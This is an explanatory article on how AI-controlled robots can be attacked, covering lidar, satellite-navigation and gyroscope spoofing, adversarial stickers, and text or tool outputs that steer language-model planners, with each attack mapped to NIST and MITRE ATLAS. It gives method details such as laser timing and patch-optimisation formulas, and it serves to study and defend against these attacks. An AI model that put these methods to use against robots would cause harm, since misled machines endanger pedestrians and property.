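# How AI-controlled robots can be attacked, and how NIST and MITRE ATLAS classify the attacks

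## The parts of an AI-controlled robot and who might attack them

An AI-controlled robot uses learned models to turn sensor readings and instructions into movement. Learned models are programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Robots of this kind include delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars, robot lawnmowers, factory vehicles and humanoids. Each has sensors, computers and motors, and most also depend on external systems, such as a phone app or the manufacturer's servers. An attacker who tampers with any of these can change where the robot goes or what it does with any arms it has.

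The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publish the two main public classifications of attacks on AI. NIST's is a taxonomy that sorts attacks into classes, partly by the attacker's goal. MITRE's is a catalogue named ATLAS, which lists the methods attackers use and calls them techniques. Both cover AI systems in general, most of which have no body. In a robot, a false sensor reading can end as force at a wheel.

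### From sensor to motor

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a yard while a pedestrian walks towards it. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a four-wheeled delivery robot on similar journeys around a university campus, and its design provides real figures for each step.

A robot's sensors turn light into images and measure wheel rotation, which software uses to compute odometry, a running estimate of the robot's movement. The campus robot needs only a colour camera and odometry. Other robots carry more sensors. The research vehicle in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) has a stereo camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Dot, the delivery robot of the American company DoorDash,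 has eight outside cameras, four radars and three lidars, according to *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce* (Tang and Rege, 2025).

Perception turns these readings into a description of the surroundings. In many robots, the description is an occupancy grid, a map that records which patches of ground are free. In the campus robot, it is a set of numbers inside a neural network, which people cannot read directly.

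The planner turns the description and a goal into a path. Five times a second, the campus robot's planner generates 64 candidate paths, each with 20 waypoints covering the next four seconds, and scores each one. The controller computes a forward speed and a turning rate from the best-scoring path's waypoints. The actuators, here the wheel motors, convert those two numbers into force.

The cycle then starts again from a slightly different spot in the yard. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this loop as a fundamental difference between attacks on robot vision and attacks on programs that label still images. A false reading changes the robot's movement, the movement changes the camera's view, and the new view affects the next movement, so a small error can grow.

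Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey, write the path as a chain of functions:

- observation: *o* = P(*s*), where *s* is the state of the surroundings
- plan: *p* = G(*u*, *o*), where *u* is the user's instruction
- action: *a* = Π(*o*, *p*)
- motor command: *c* = K(*a*, *x*), where *x* is the robot's own state
- new state of the robot: *x*′ = E(*x*, *c*)

The controller's work is split into two parts, Π and K. The observation *o* appears in both the plan and the action, so a monitor that only compares the action with the plan will not detect a false observation that has shaped both.

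The campus robot has one more part, and it sits far from the yard. Over a 4G mobile connection the robot sends its camera image, with the leading candidate paths drawn on it, to a vision-language model in the cloud, an AI model that takes in images and text and puts out text. The model returns the number of one path. Its answer arrives 1.5 to 3 seconds late, when the robot has already moved on. Peng and colleagues compared ways of using the late answer, with a human supervisor who took over whenever the robot was about to leave the pavement or hit something:

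| How the robot used the cloud model | Human takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Not at all (planner alone) | 3.49 |
| Followed its chosen path directly | 8.15 |
| Mixed its choice into the scores of fresh paths, with less weight as it aged | 0.87 |

These trials covered only five routes and included no attacks, but the cloud model made the robot perform better or much worse depending on how the software handled delay. An attacker who could only slow the connection would therefore have some influence over a robot that acts on old answers.

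### Three designs

Robot makers arrange perception, planning and control in three main ways. The arrangement matters for security because it determines which intermediate results anyone can inspect before the robot moves.

**Separate modules.** Engineers write perception, planner and controller as distinct programs, each with a defined output. Dot is close to this design. Tang and Rege describe learned models that predict how other road users will act and how the robot should drive, with a conventional search algorithm as a safety net. The small research robot in *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (2025) separates the modules more fully. Mapping and path planning run as separate programs on one computer, while a second chip drives the motors and has its own failsafe. Engineers can test each module's output, but the design's weakness is that each module tends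 to accept the previous one's output without checking it.

**A language-model planner with fixed skills.** A large language model, often one that also accepts images, turns a request into a sequence of ready-made actions. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon. Engineers connected Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and gave the model a short list of tools for going to a place, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. Spot's existing software did the walking and grasping. After each call, the tool returned a sentence, for instance that the robot could not pick anything up with a full hand, which the model used to choose its next call.

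The model could not make Spot do anything outside the list. This limits what a deceived model can cause, but an attacker may only want Spot to grasp the wrong object, which the list permits. An attacker could also use the returned sentences to influence the robot, because the model acts on them.

A **vision-language-action model (VLA)** is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. One example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, introduced in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the company Apptronik. When told to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin. A smaller version of the model runs on the robot's own computer.

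Such a model may turn an instruction into movement without producing a readable plan, so a monitor may have only the instruction and the movement to check. VLAs also differ in whether their weights are public. Google keeps its VLA's weights closed, while Gong and colleagues list OpenVLA and π0, two models common in research, as public. Anyone can download a public model and search it for weaknesses at leisure, which is the starting point for a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the model.

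These designs increasingly appear together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model that developers can give a VLA as a tool, so that a language-model planner directs a single network. Tang and Rege write that DoorDash is building one driving model to cover roads, pavements and driveways in a single pass.

### The machine outside the shell

A robot's programs exchange data through software called middleware. The most common is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which normally runs over a messaging standard named DDS. A program publishes messages under a named topic, such as the lidar scan, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. The research robot with the separate motor chip runs its link to Amazon's cloud as a ROS 2 program alongside the mapper and the planner, so little separates its steering from the internet.

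Some robots rely mostly on sensors and computers outside their own bodies. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes six robots at a Volvo truck plant that carry mufflers to the assembly line, making up to 130 trips a day among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. The designers removed expensive sensors and computers from the robots. Instead, ceiling cameras watch the floor, and a local computer cluster works out where each robot is and where it should go. An attacker who wanted to mislead these robots would do better to target the cameras or the cluster than the robots themselves.

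Dot drives itself, but customers open its locked compartment with the DoorDash app, and remote operators can step in when it has trouble, according to DoorDash's *Meet Dot*. The app, the operators' consoles and the servers behind them are therefore also parts of the robot that an attacker could target. Coco 2, a rival that Coco Robotics (2026) launched in February, processes its driving data on board without relying on a cloud connection, which removes one route into the steering. But Coco also uses data from its robots' journeys to improve the models that the whole fleet runs, so an attacker could still affect the steering through that data.

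### Where an attacker can stand

The attack surface of a system is the set of all points where an attacker can put something in or take something out. A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, as when words on a sign become text in a planner's input, or a message from the internet becomes a motor command. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that every added ability widens the attack surface. A face-recognition door lock exposes only its sensing. A museum guide robot adds conversation, a self-driving car adds route planning, a humanoid adds hands, and a robot with long-term memory adds stored information that an attacker can corrupt and exploit later.

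Liu and colleagues use "attack surface" more narrowly, for the first trust boundary that the attacker breaks. They record separately how the attack works, how it spreads and what it causes. A printed command in the yard and a pattern that scrambles the camera image might send the robot to the same wrong door. The robot reads the printed command correctly, but its design wrongly lets it treat text on a sign as an order. The scrambling pattern makes the robot misread the scene, so a more accurate camera model would help only against that attack.

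Which boundary an attacker can break depends on what the attacker can reach.

| Attacker's reach | What the attacker can change | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Signs, stickers, objects, sound or light along the route | Sensors and perception; the planner, if it reads text |
| Radio range | Satellite-navigation signals; Bluetooth and Wi-Fi messages | Sensors; the robot's own software |
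| The network | Traffic between robot, app and cloud; account permissions | Middleware, planner or controller |
| The user's command channel | Typed or spoken requests | Language-model planner or VLA |
| The training data | Training examples, model files, third-party components | Any learned part, before the robot goes to work |
| The hardware | Ports, storage, chips, wiring | Any part |

An attacker's access to the robot doesn't determine how much they know about its model. A person standing in the yard with a sticker has no access to the robot's network, but may have designed the sticker at home using a downloaded copy of the same model. Someone with the user's login may know nothing about the model except its answers, which makes theirs a black-box attack.

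The positions also differ in how many robots they expose. A sticker affects the robots that pass it. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive a DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, and in February 2026 he found that an app built for that purpose could reach about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries through DJI's servers, as Sims reported in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*. He could steer them and look through their cameras. DJI fixed the flaw soon after learning of it. Poisoned training data could affect as many robots, but the attacker would have to wait for the maker to train and ship the model.

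Attackers can move from one row of the table to another. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how an attack on a humanoid robot began over Bluetooth and ended with full control of the operating system, roughly the access an attacker could hope to get by opening the casing. Attackers usually don't seem to need physical contact. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) mentions a new database of robot flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit without touching the robot.

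### Safety and security

Robot makers have long practiced safety engineering, which estimates how often parts fail and what happens when they do. Its methods assume that faults are accidental. Suppose a robot has two sensors that each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 crossings, and that their failures are independent. Both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million crossings, so the second sensor seems worth buying. But an attacker who finds a single object or signal that defeats both sensors can make them fail together every time, and can choose the worst moment to do it. Security engineers therefore have to start from what an attacker could do, which past failure rates do little to predict.

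A safety failure and a security failure may look identical to a bystander. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to detect an obstacle and collides with it. This is a safety failure if it happens by chance, and a security failure if someone deliberately placed a patch that caused it.

Protections against accidents can fail against deliberate attacks. A common failsafe stops the motors when commands stop arriving, but it doesn't block well-formed commands that arrive on time from an unauthorized sender. The emergency stop on Yarbo's yard robots had a similar gap. According to Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine, the researcher Andreas Makris found that a remote operator could unlock the mower after someone had pressed the physical stop button. The button works well for a jammed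 blade, but its designers had apparently not considered a remote operator who wanted the blade to turn.

The car industry faced this problem earlier. In 2015, hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on the road, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023).

Liu and colleagues point out that many attacks that succeed as text fail in the physical world, because the target is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill or a collision check blocks the movement. But a movement that does happen cannot be undone the way text can be deleted, and the harm depends heavily on the robot's mass and speed. Dot weighs 350 pounds (159 kg) and travels at up to 20 miles per hour (8.9 metres per second). Its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is about 6,300 joules at that speed and about 140 joules at a walking pace of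 3 miles per hour, some 44 times less.

A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a speed limit that the attacker cannot lift reduces the harm from almost any attack on the list. DoorDash's robot Dot slows to walking speed on pavements. How well this protects against an attacker depends on which part of the robot enforces the limit. A limit that relies on the robot's estimate of its location would fail if that estimate failed.

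## False signals to lidar, satellite navigation and motion sensors

A robot uses sensor readings to estimate its position and detect obstacles, and an attacker can falsify many of these readings from outside the machine. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming drowns out the real signal and leaves the robot without a usable reading. Neither attack requires a password or a connection to the robot's network.

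### Lidar

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and *t* is the delay. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds therefore reads as 300,000,000 × 0.0000002 / 2 = 30 metres. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions, and the results form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots.

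A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from other light that arrives during the measurement, as Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar can record an object at 15 metres, even if the road there is empty. Attackers can use this to add objects to the lidar's data or remove them.

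The earliest method of adding false objects, from 2015, replayed the lidar's own pulses. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that this created false points only beyond the attacker's device, because the light had to reach the device first. To put a false car right in front of a vehicle, the attacker must predict when and where the lidar will fire next.

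Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured how well lidar spoofing works in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a study of nine lidars. One was the Velodyne VLP-16, an older model used in most earlier experiments. From up to 10 metres away, the team made it register more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and could arrange them in the shape of a car or a person. Of the seven lidars in this test, the VLP-16 was the only one on which the attacker could choose the shape.

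Newer lidars resist false signals because they randomly vary the time between pulses. Manufacturers added this feature to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but it also makes the lidar register an attacker's pulses at scattered distances. The team simulated this scattering and tested object detectors on the resulting point clouds. A false car fooled most detectors at least 88% of the time without randomised timing, but the average success rate fell to 34% or less with it.

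An attacker can hide an object such as a pedestrian without predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, so that nearly every measurement picks up a false return and the pedestrian's outline is lost in noise. Randomising the lidar's timing does little to stop this, because the false pulses arrive continuously. Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, firing pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejecting echoes whose gap is wrong.

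Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested flooding on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). An infrared camera located the lidar on an approaching car, and a motorised mount kept the lasers pointed at it from as far as 110 metres away. The object detector missed a pedestrian standing beside the lane in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, when the car was travelling at 60 km/h with a newer lidar that randomises its timing. The car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time.

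The attack was less effective against a lidar with fingerprinting. The team paused the laser whenever the lidar was scanning elsewhere, which let the laser fire faster without overheating. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 metres, but in only half of those between 20 and 30 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian about as often at 20 to 30 metres with no attack, so the attack seems to have made little difference at the distances that mattered most.

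A person drove the car in those trials, so the false readings did not control it. The team also ran a closed-loop test, in which a small self-driving vehicle acted on the attacked readings while travelling at 5 km/h. It drove into an inflatable mock car that it normally stopped 7 metres short of. In a separate trial at 15 km/h, a false wall kept the vehicle stationary for as long as the attack continued. The vehicle used an older lidar, and robotaxi companies may have their own protections.

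Many robots also use lidar to locate themselves. Their software compares each scan with earlier ones and finds the movement that best aligns them, a method called scan matching. If a false wall slides towards the robot, the software may calculate that the robot has moved towards the wall. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *D-SLAMSpoof*. They simulated spoofers at 100 places along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful when the position error reached 3 metres. A stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases and a moving one in 87.2%.

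In an indoor test with a real laser and a moving sensor rig, the attack's success rate was close to 100% against three positioning programs. That figure comes from processing the recorded data 100 times with different random starting values, so it reflects the software's behaviour more than how reliably someone could aim the laser. An earlier attack, *SLAMSpoof* (2025), caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres on ground vehicles, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

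All these attacks need sustained aim at a moving target, as *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out, and the false points disappear when the laser stops. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference instead of lasers to manipulate lidar output. A check on the light pulses might not catch a signal that enters through the electronics.

### Satellite navigation

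GPS is the best known of several global navigation satellite systems. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. The signal travels only one way, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

The receiver's clock is also slightly wrong, which adds an unknown. For satellite *i*, the measured range is

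*ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *c* × *b*

where *x* is the receiver's position, *sᵢ* is the satellite's position and *b* is the clock error. Position has three coordinates, so the receiver needs four satellites to solve for everything. If an attacker delayed all the signals by the same microsecond, the receiver would put the extra 300 metres down to its clock and its position would not change. To move the position, the attacker has to give each imitation satellite a different delay, so that they all agree on one false place.

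Attackers can imitate civil satellite navigation signals because the signals are public, unprotected and very weak by the time they reach the ground, according to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025). Most civil signals also carry no proof of who sent them, according to *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), which models an attack with a fixed range offset that gives a drone a steady position error. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, describes how such attacks usually unfold in conflict areas. Jamming makes the receiver lose the true satellites, and when it searches for them again, it locks onto the stronger false signals.

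Militaries interfere with satellite navigation mainly to throw off drones and missiles, but most public figures come from ships, because ships broadcast their positions and analysts can see when those positions are clearly wrong. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began. Some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 incidents, typically lasting three to four hours each, affecting 655 vessels. *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that the daily number of affected ships passed 1,650 on 7 March.

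The Baltic has a similar problem on a smaller scale. A monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm recorded 11 cases of jamming or spoofing in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in the first part of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). One cargo ship had no usable signal for a full day in July. Its autopilot stopped working, and the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass, a fallback that a delivery robot lacks. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports a wider survey by Georgia Tech. Interference also occurs far from any war. Haley and Goward's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026) describes a January episode involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

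Most of these incidents did no physical damage. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision from satellite navigation interference in 2025, which together cost close to $100 million. Crews usually notice when their ship's reported position is on land, and they can check it against radar and what they see through the windows.

Drones have fewer backups when satellite navigation fails. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a light show in Hong Kong where jamming brought down 46 drones. Spoofing can be subtler than jamming. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), false positions shifted a simulated drone's estimated latitude by about 33 metres every three seconds. The test fed those positions into the link between the simulated sensor and the autopilot, so it did not include the difficult step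 of taking over a real receiver by radio.

### Motion sensors

A gyroscope measures how fast a robot is turning, and an accelerometer measures changes in its speed. In most robots these are chips containing a tiny mass on springs. A gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating, and when the robot turns, the rotation pushes the mass sideways. The chip calculates the rate of turn from this sideways movement.

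Sound can also move the mass. Each mass has a resonant frequency, at which small, well-timed pushes build up into large movements, as they do on a playground swing. For gyroscopes, this frequency is often too high for people to hear. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the first published attack, in which researchers crashed a drone they had built themselves. A plain tone makes the measured rotation rate alternate between positive and negative, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). This can destabilise a drone but not steer it.

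Steering depends on aliasing, a side effect of measuring a fast vibration too rarely. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) set out the arithmetic in *Injected and Delivered*. If the sound has frequency *F* and the chip takes *Fₛ* readings a second, then

*F* = *n* × *Fₛ* + *ε*

where *n* is a whole number, and the readings trace a wave with the much lower frequency *ε*. Suppose a chip takes 200 readings a second and the sound vibrates 20,000 times a second. Exactly 100 vibrations fit between readings, so each reading catches the mass at the same point in its swing, and the result is a constant rate of turn from a robot that is standing still. At 20,001 vibrations a second, the false rate rises and falls once a second.

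A small constant error matters because the software adds up rates of turn to get a heading. An error of 2 degrees a second becomes 20 degrees after 10 seconds. A robot moving at 3 miles per hour that steered to cancel this imaginary turn would be about 2.3 metres off course by then, unless another sensor corrected the error.

Holding the error constant is hard. In the example above, if the number of readings per second drifted by only 0.01, the false wave would shift by one cycle per second. Tu and colleagues varied the sound to shape the wave so that it pushed the heading mostly in one direction. They tested 25 devices, including self-balancing scooters and virtual-reality headsets. Sound affected 23 of them, and the team could partly control 17.

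In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used the method to change a robot's decisions. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. False gyroscope readings made the gimbal turn the camera to correct movements that had not happened, so the picture lurched. The tracking software assumes that objects move smoothly from frame to frame, and the lurch caused it to follow a different person.

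The team reports a 95.5% success rate in physical tests, but that includes trials in which the drone only lost its target. The drone switched to the attacker's chosen person in 79.1% of trials overall, and in 60% of those with a commercial drone in flight. For the flights, the team fixed a sound transducer to the gimbal housing, which an attacker could do only with access to the drone beforehand. The tests without contact used a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from a drone on a bench. Long-range sound devices might extend that range, but the team did not try one on a flying drone.

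### Radar, ultrasound and cameras

Car radar and ultrasonic parking sensors have similar weaknesses. The radar sends out radio waves whose frequency changes steadily and calculates distance from the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies. An attacker who sends back a shifted copy can change the measured distance. The road study by Sato and colleagues cites a 2019 demonstration of this. Ultrasonic parking sensors time echoes, and *Light Commands* (2020) cites experiments that used sound waves to overwhelm the sensors and to create false echoes.

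A bright light can blind a camera by saturating its pixels, much as jamming overwhelms a receiver. The loss is usually obvious. Tesla's cars, for instance, warn the driver when all three front cameras stop working properly. A projected image is harder to detect because the camera still works correctly. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle read projected traffic signs as real ones. This attack is closely related to those that use printed patterns and altered objects. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt an image inside the camera, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes a way to detect it.

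The results below are hard to compare, because each study counts a different outcome as success.

| Study | Equipment | Distance and target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, lidar comparison | Pulsed laser | 2–10 m; stationary lidar | Over 6,000 false points on one older model |
| Sato and colleagues, road tests | Laser array on a motorised mount | Up to 110 m; car at 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden in at least 96% of measurements until 20 m |
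| Nagata and colleagues | Pulsed laser on a tracking turntable | Indoors; moving sensor rig | Position error of 3 m or more in nearly 100% of runs |
| *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* | Simulator | Simulated drone in flight | Estimated latitude shifted 33 m every 3 seconds |
| Tu and colleagues | Loudspeakers or transducers | Several metres assumed; consumer devices | 17 of 25 devices partly controllable |
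| Li and colleagues, bench | Loudspeaker | About 10 cm; stationary drone | Switched target in 84% of trials |
| Li and colleagues, flight | Transducer fixed to the gimbal | In contact; hovering drone | Switched target in 60% of trials |

### Defences, and attacks on several sensors

Randomised pulses cost little and work immediately, which is why *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) described them as probably the most appealing protection for lidar. They work fairly well against false objects. Today's pulse fingerprints are too simple to stop flooding, because a rapid enough stream of pulses matches the expected gap by chance. A longer fingerprint would need more pulses, and the extra laser power could harm people's eyes.

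The chip that Nonaka and colleagues built avoids that problem by also varying the relative strength of the two pulses, which adds randomness without adding pulses. In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, 73% of measurements survived flooding with the check, and none survived without it. The team applied the check to recorded data afterwards and has not yet shown it working live. It would also need a separate defence against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses.

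Another approach is to repair the data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise and holds too little structure to recover the scene. Its method therefore starts from the full light signal the receiver recorded, before the lidar reduces it to points. Most commercial lidars don't give users that signal.

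In satellite navigation, the closest equivalent to a fingerprint is a digital signature on the broadcast message, which Europe's Galileo system has offered to civilian receivers since 2025. The signature stops attackers from forging messages, but a receiver calculates its distance from a satellite using the message's arrival time. An attacker can therefore change the calculated distance by recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late, which leaves the signature intact.

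Robots can also check one sensor against another. Nagata and colleagues compared lidar and inertial estimates of a robot's movement, and switched to the inertial estimate when the two disagreed. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the attacks. But the inertial estimate drifts over time, so a robot can rely on it only during short attacks.

Any such check has to tolerate small disagreements, because sensors disagree slightly even when nobody is attacking them. If it ignores speed differences below 0.1 metres per second, an attacker who stays just under that limit can shift the estimated position by almost 3 metres in 30 seconds. An error of 0.29 metres, which the attacker would reach in about three seconds, may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

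*SSD* (2025) reports much the same pattern for satellite spoofing in self-driving cars. Combining satellite, inertial and lidar data greatly weakens the effect of a constant false offset, but carefully built false positions can still get through during periods when the combined estimate is uncertain enough.

An attacker might also attack several sensors at once. Adding a second lidar gives limited protection, because usually only one of a car's lidars covers each area around it, and an attacker could run several spoofers, as Sato and colleagues point out. Sensors that work on different physical principles protect better, because an attacker will usually need a separate signal for each. But one kind of signal can sometimes affect several sensors. Li and colleagues cite work in which lasers, like sound, disturbed motion sensors through vibration, and *Light Commands* cites a sound attack on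 software that combines several motion sensors. None of the experiments above attacked a lidar and a motion sensor on the same moving robot, and the difficulty of doing so is probably the best argument for using different kinds of sensors.

Sato and colleagues suggest that a robot slow down when its sensors disagree, which reduces the harm from a collision. But an attacker who only wants to block a road or strand a delivery robot could trigger that response with crude jamming.

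### Whether these are attacks on AI

NIST's taxonomy classifies an attack as evasion when it changes the input of a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. MITRE ATLAS has a matching technique, Evade AI Model. ATLAS also has a technique called Physical Environment Access, for attackers who influence a model through the place where it collects its data. NIST has a separate class for attacks on availability, which keep a system from working when its users need it.

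Whether lidar spoofing counts as evasion depends on how closely the false data resembles data from a real object. Earlier attackers could inject at most about 200 points, while a real car close ahead produces about 2,000, so they relied on a weakness in the model that made it classify a sparse pattern as a car. With 6,000 points, an attacker can reproduce the full pattern of a car. A detector that then reports a car has classified its input correctly, and retraining it to ignore such patterns would make it ignore real cars.

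The collision with the mock car is a stronger example because the attack succeeded without deceiving any AI. The vehicle's lidar software grouped nearby points into objects using a fixed geometric rule rather than a learned model.

Other cases are mixed. Sato and colleagues scattered the points of a false car to imitate randomised timing. This cut the attack's success by 84% for a detector trained on one public dataset but did not reduce it for the same design trained on another, so better training would help there. In the drone attack, the tracker produced a wrong result from genuine camera images, which fits evasion well, although the false signal entered through a gyroscope.

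| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse false points that exploit a detector | Evasion | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model |
| Complete false car or wall | Evasion only in a loose sense | Physical Environment Access |
| Flooding that hides a pedestrian | Evasion by effect; also a loss of availability | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model by effect |
| Lidar or satellite spoofing that shifts position | No clear class unless a learned model uses the position | Physical Environment Access, on the same condition |
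| Sound that makes a camera tracker switch target | Evasion | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model |
| False radar or ultrasonic echoes | No clear class if fixed rules process them | Physical Environment Access, if a model uses them |
| Jamming or camera blinding | Loss of availability | Closest to Denial of AI Service, which mainly concerns floods of requests |

All of these false signals can arguably be counted as attacks on AI, since a robot's model acts on the false data and a very good model might notice that a wall had appeared from nowhere. But the label affects who looks for the fix. A company that classifies a complete false car in the lidar data as evasion may spend its effort on retraining the model, when the remedy is to change the lidar's pulses or add a second kind of sensor.

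## Stickers, patches and objects that mislead robot vision

An adversarial patch is a visual pattern that can make a robot misread a scene. The camera accurately records a sticker on a stop sign, for example, but the learned model that interprets the image may misread the sign. A patch may be a sticker, a poster, an object's texture, a projection or a picture on a screen. Many experiments target road signs because anyone can reach them and missing a stop sign is obviously dangerous.

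### How a pattern changes a model's output

An image model uses pixel values to calculate scores, such as 0.8 for "stop sign". Software can work out how much that score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers use a similar calculation in training to adjust the model's internal weights until its scores are right. An attacker instead adjusts the pixels of the patch, in many small steps, until the score for "stop sign" is low. People can usually still read the sign because they rely on different details of the image.

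A patch designed for a single photograph tends to fail outdoors, where the camera sees it from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Printing also alters its colours. Attackers therefore optimise the patch over the range of conditions they expect:

choose *p* to minimise E[ *L*( *f*( *x* ⊕ *t*(*p*) ), *y* ) ]

- *p* is the patch, and *x* is an image of the scene without it
- *t* is one set of viewing conditions, which shrinks the patch for distance, skews it for angle, and changes its brightness, sharpness and colours
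- ⊕ means pasting the altered patch into the image
- *f* is the model, *y* is the output the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*
- E is the average over many scenes and viewing conditions

The attacker looks for the pattern that brings the model's output closest to the desired one, on average, across the views a passing robot is likely to get.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of this formula against simulated cars, adding penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If a model outputs braking as a number *b* between 0 and 1, the loss for an attack that aims to stop the car is 1 − *b*. Viewing conditions mattered a great deal. In a test on one driving program, a patch optimised without corrections for light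 and colour failed to stop the car, as did a patch of random noise.

An average can conceal particular conditions in which the patch fails. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, therefore optimised for the worst case:

choose *p* to minimise max over *c* of *L*( *f*( *x* changed by *c*, with *p* ), *y* )

Here *c* is a small change to the background or to the model's other inputs. The software searches for the change that weakens the patch most, improves the patch to better withstand that change, and repeats both steps.

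Both calculations need the model's weights. An attacker without them can design the patch on a public model and try it on the target, which researchers call a transfer attack. Much of the disagreement about real-world risk is about how often this works.

### Road signs, from the laboratory to commercial cars

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, probably the best-known study of this kind. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a sign classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The car only carried the camera, and the classifier did not control it. The classifier also didn't have to find the sign, because it received images already cropped to it. The press nonetheless took the result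 as a warning about self-driving cars.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack on a commercial system, in which printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign reader in real driving conditions.

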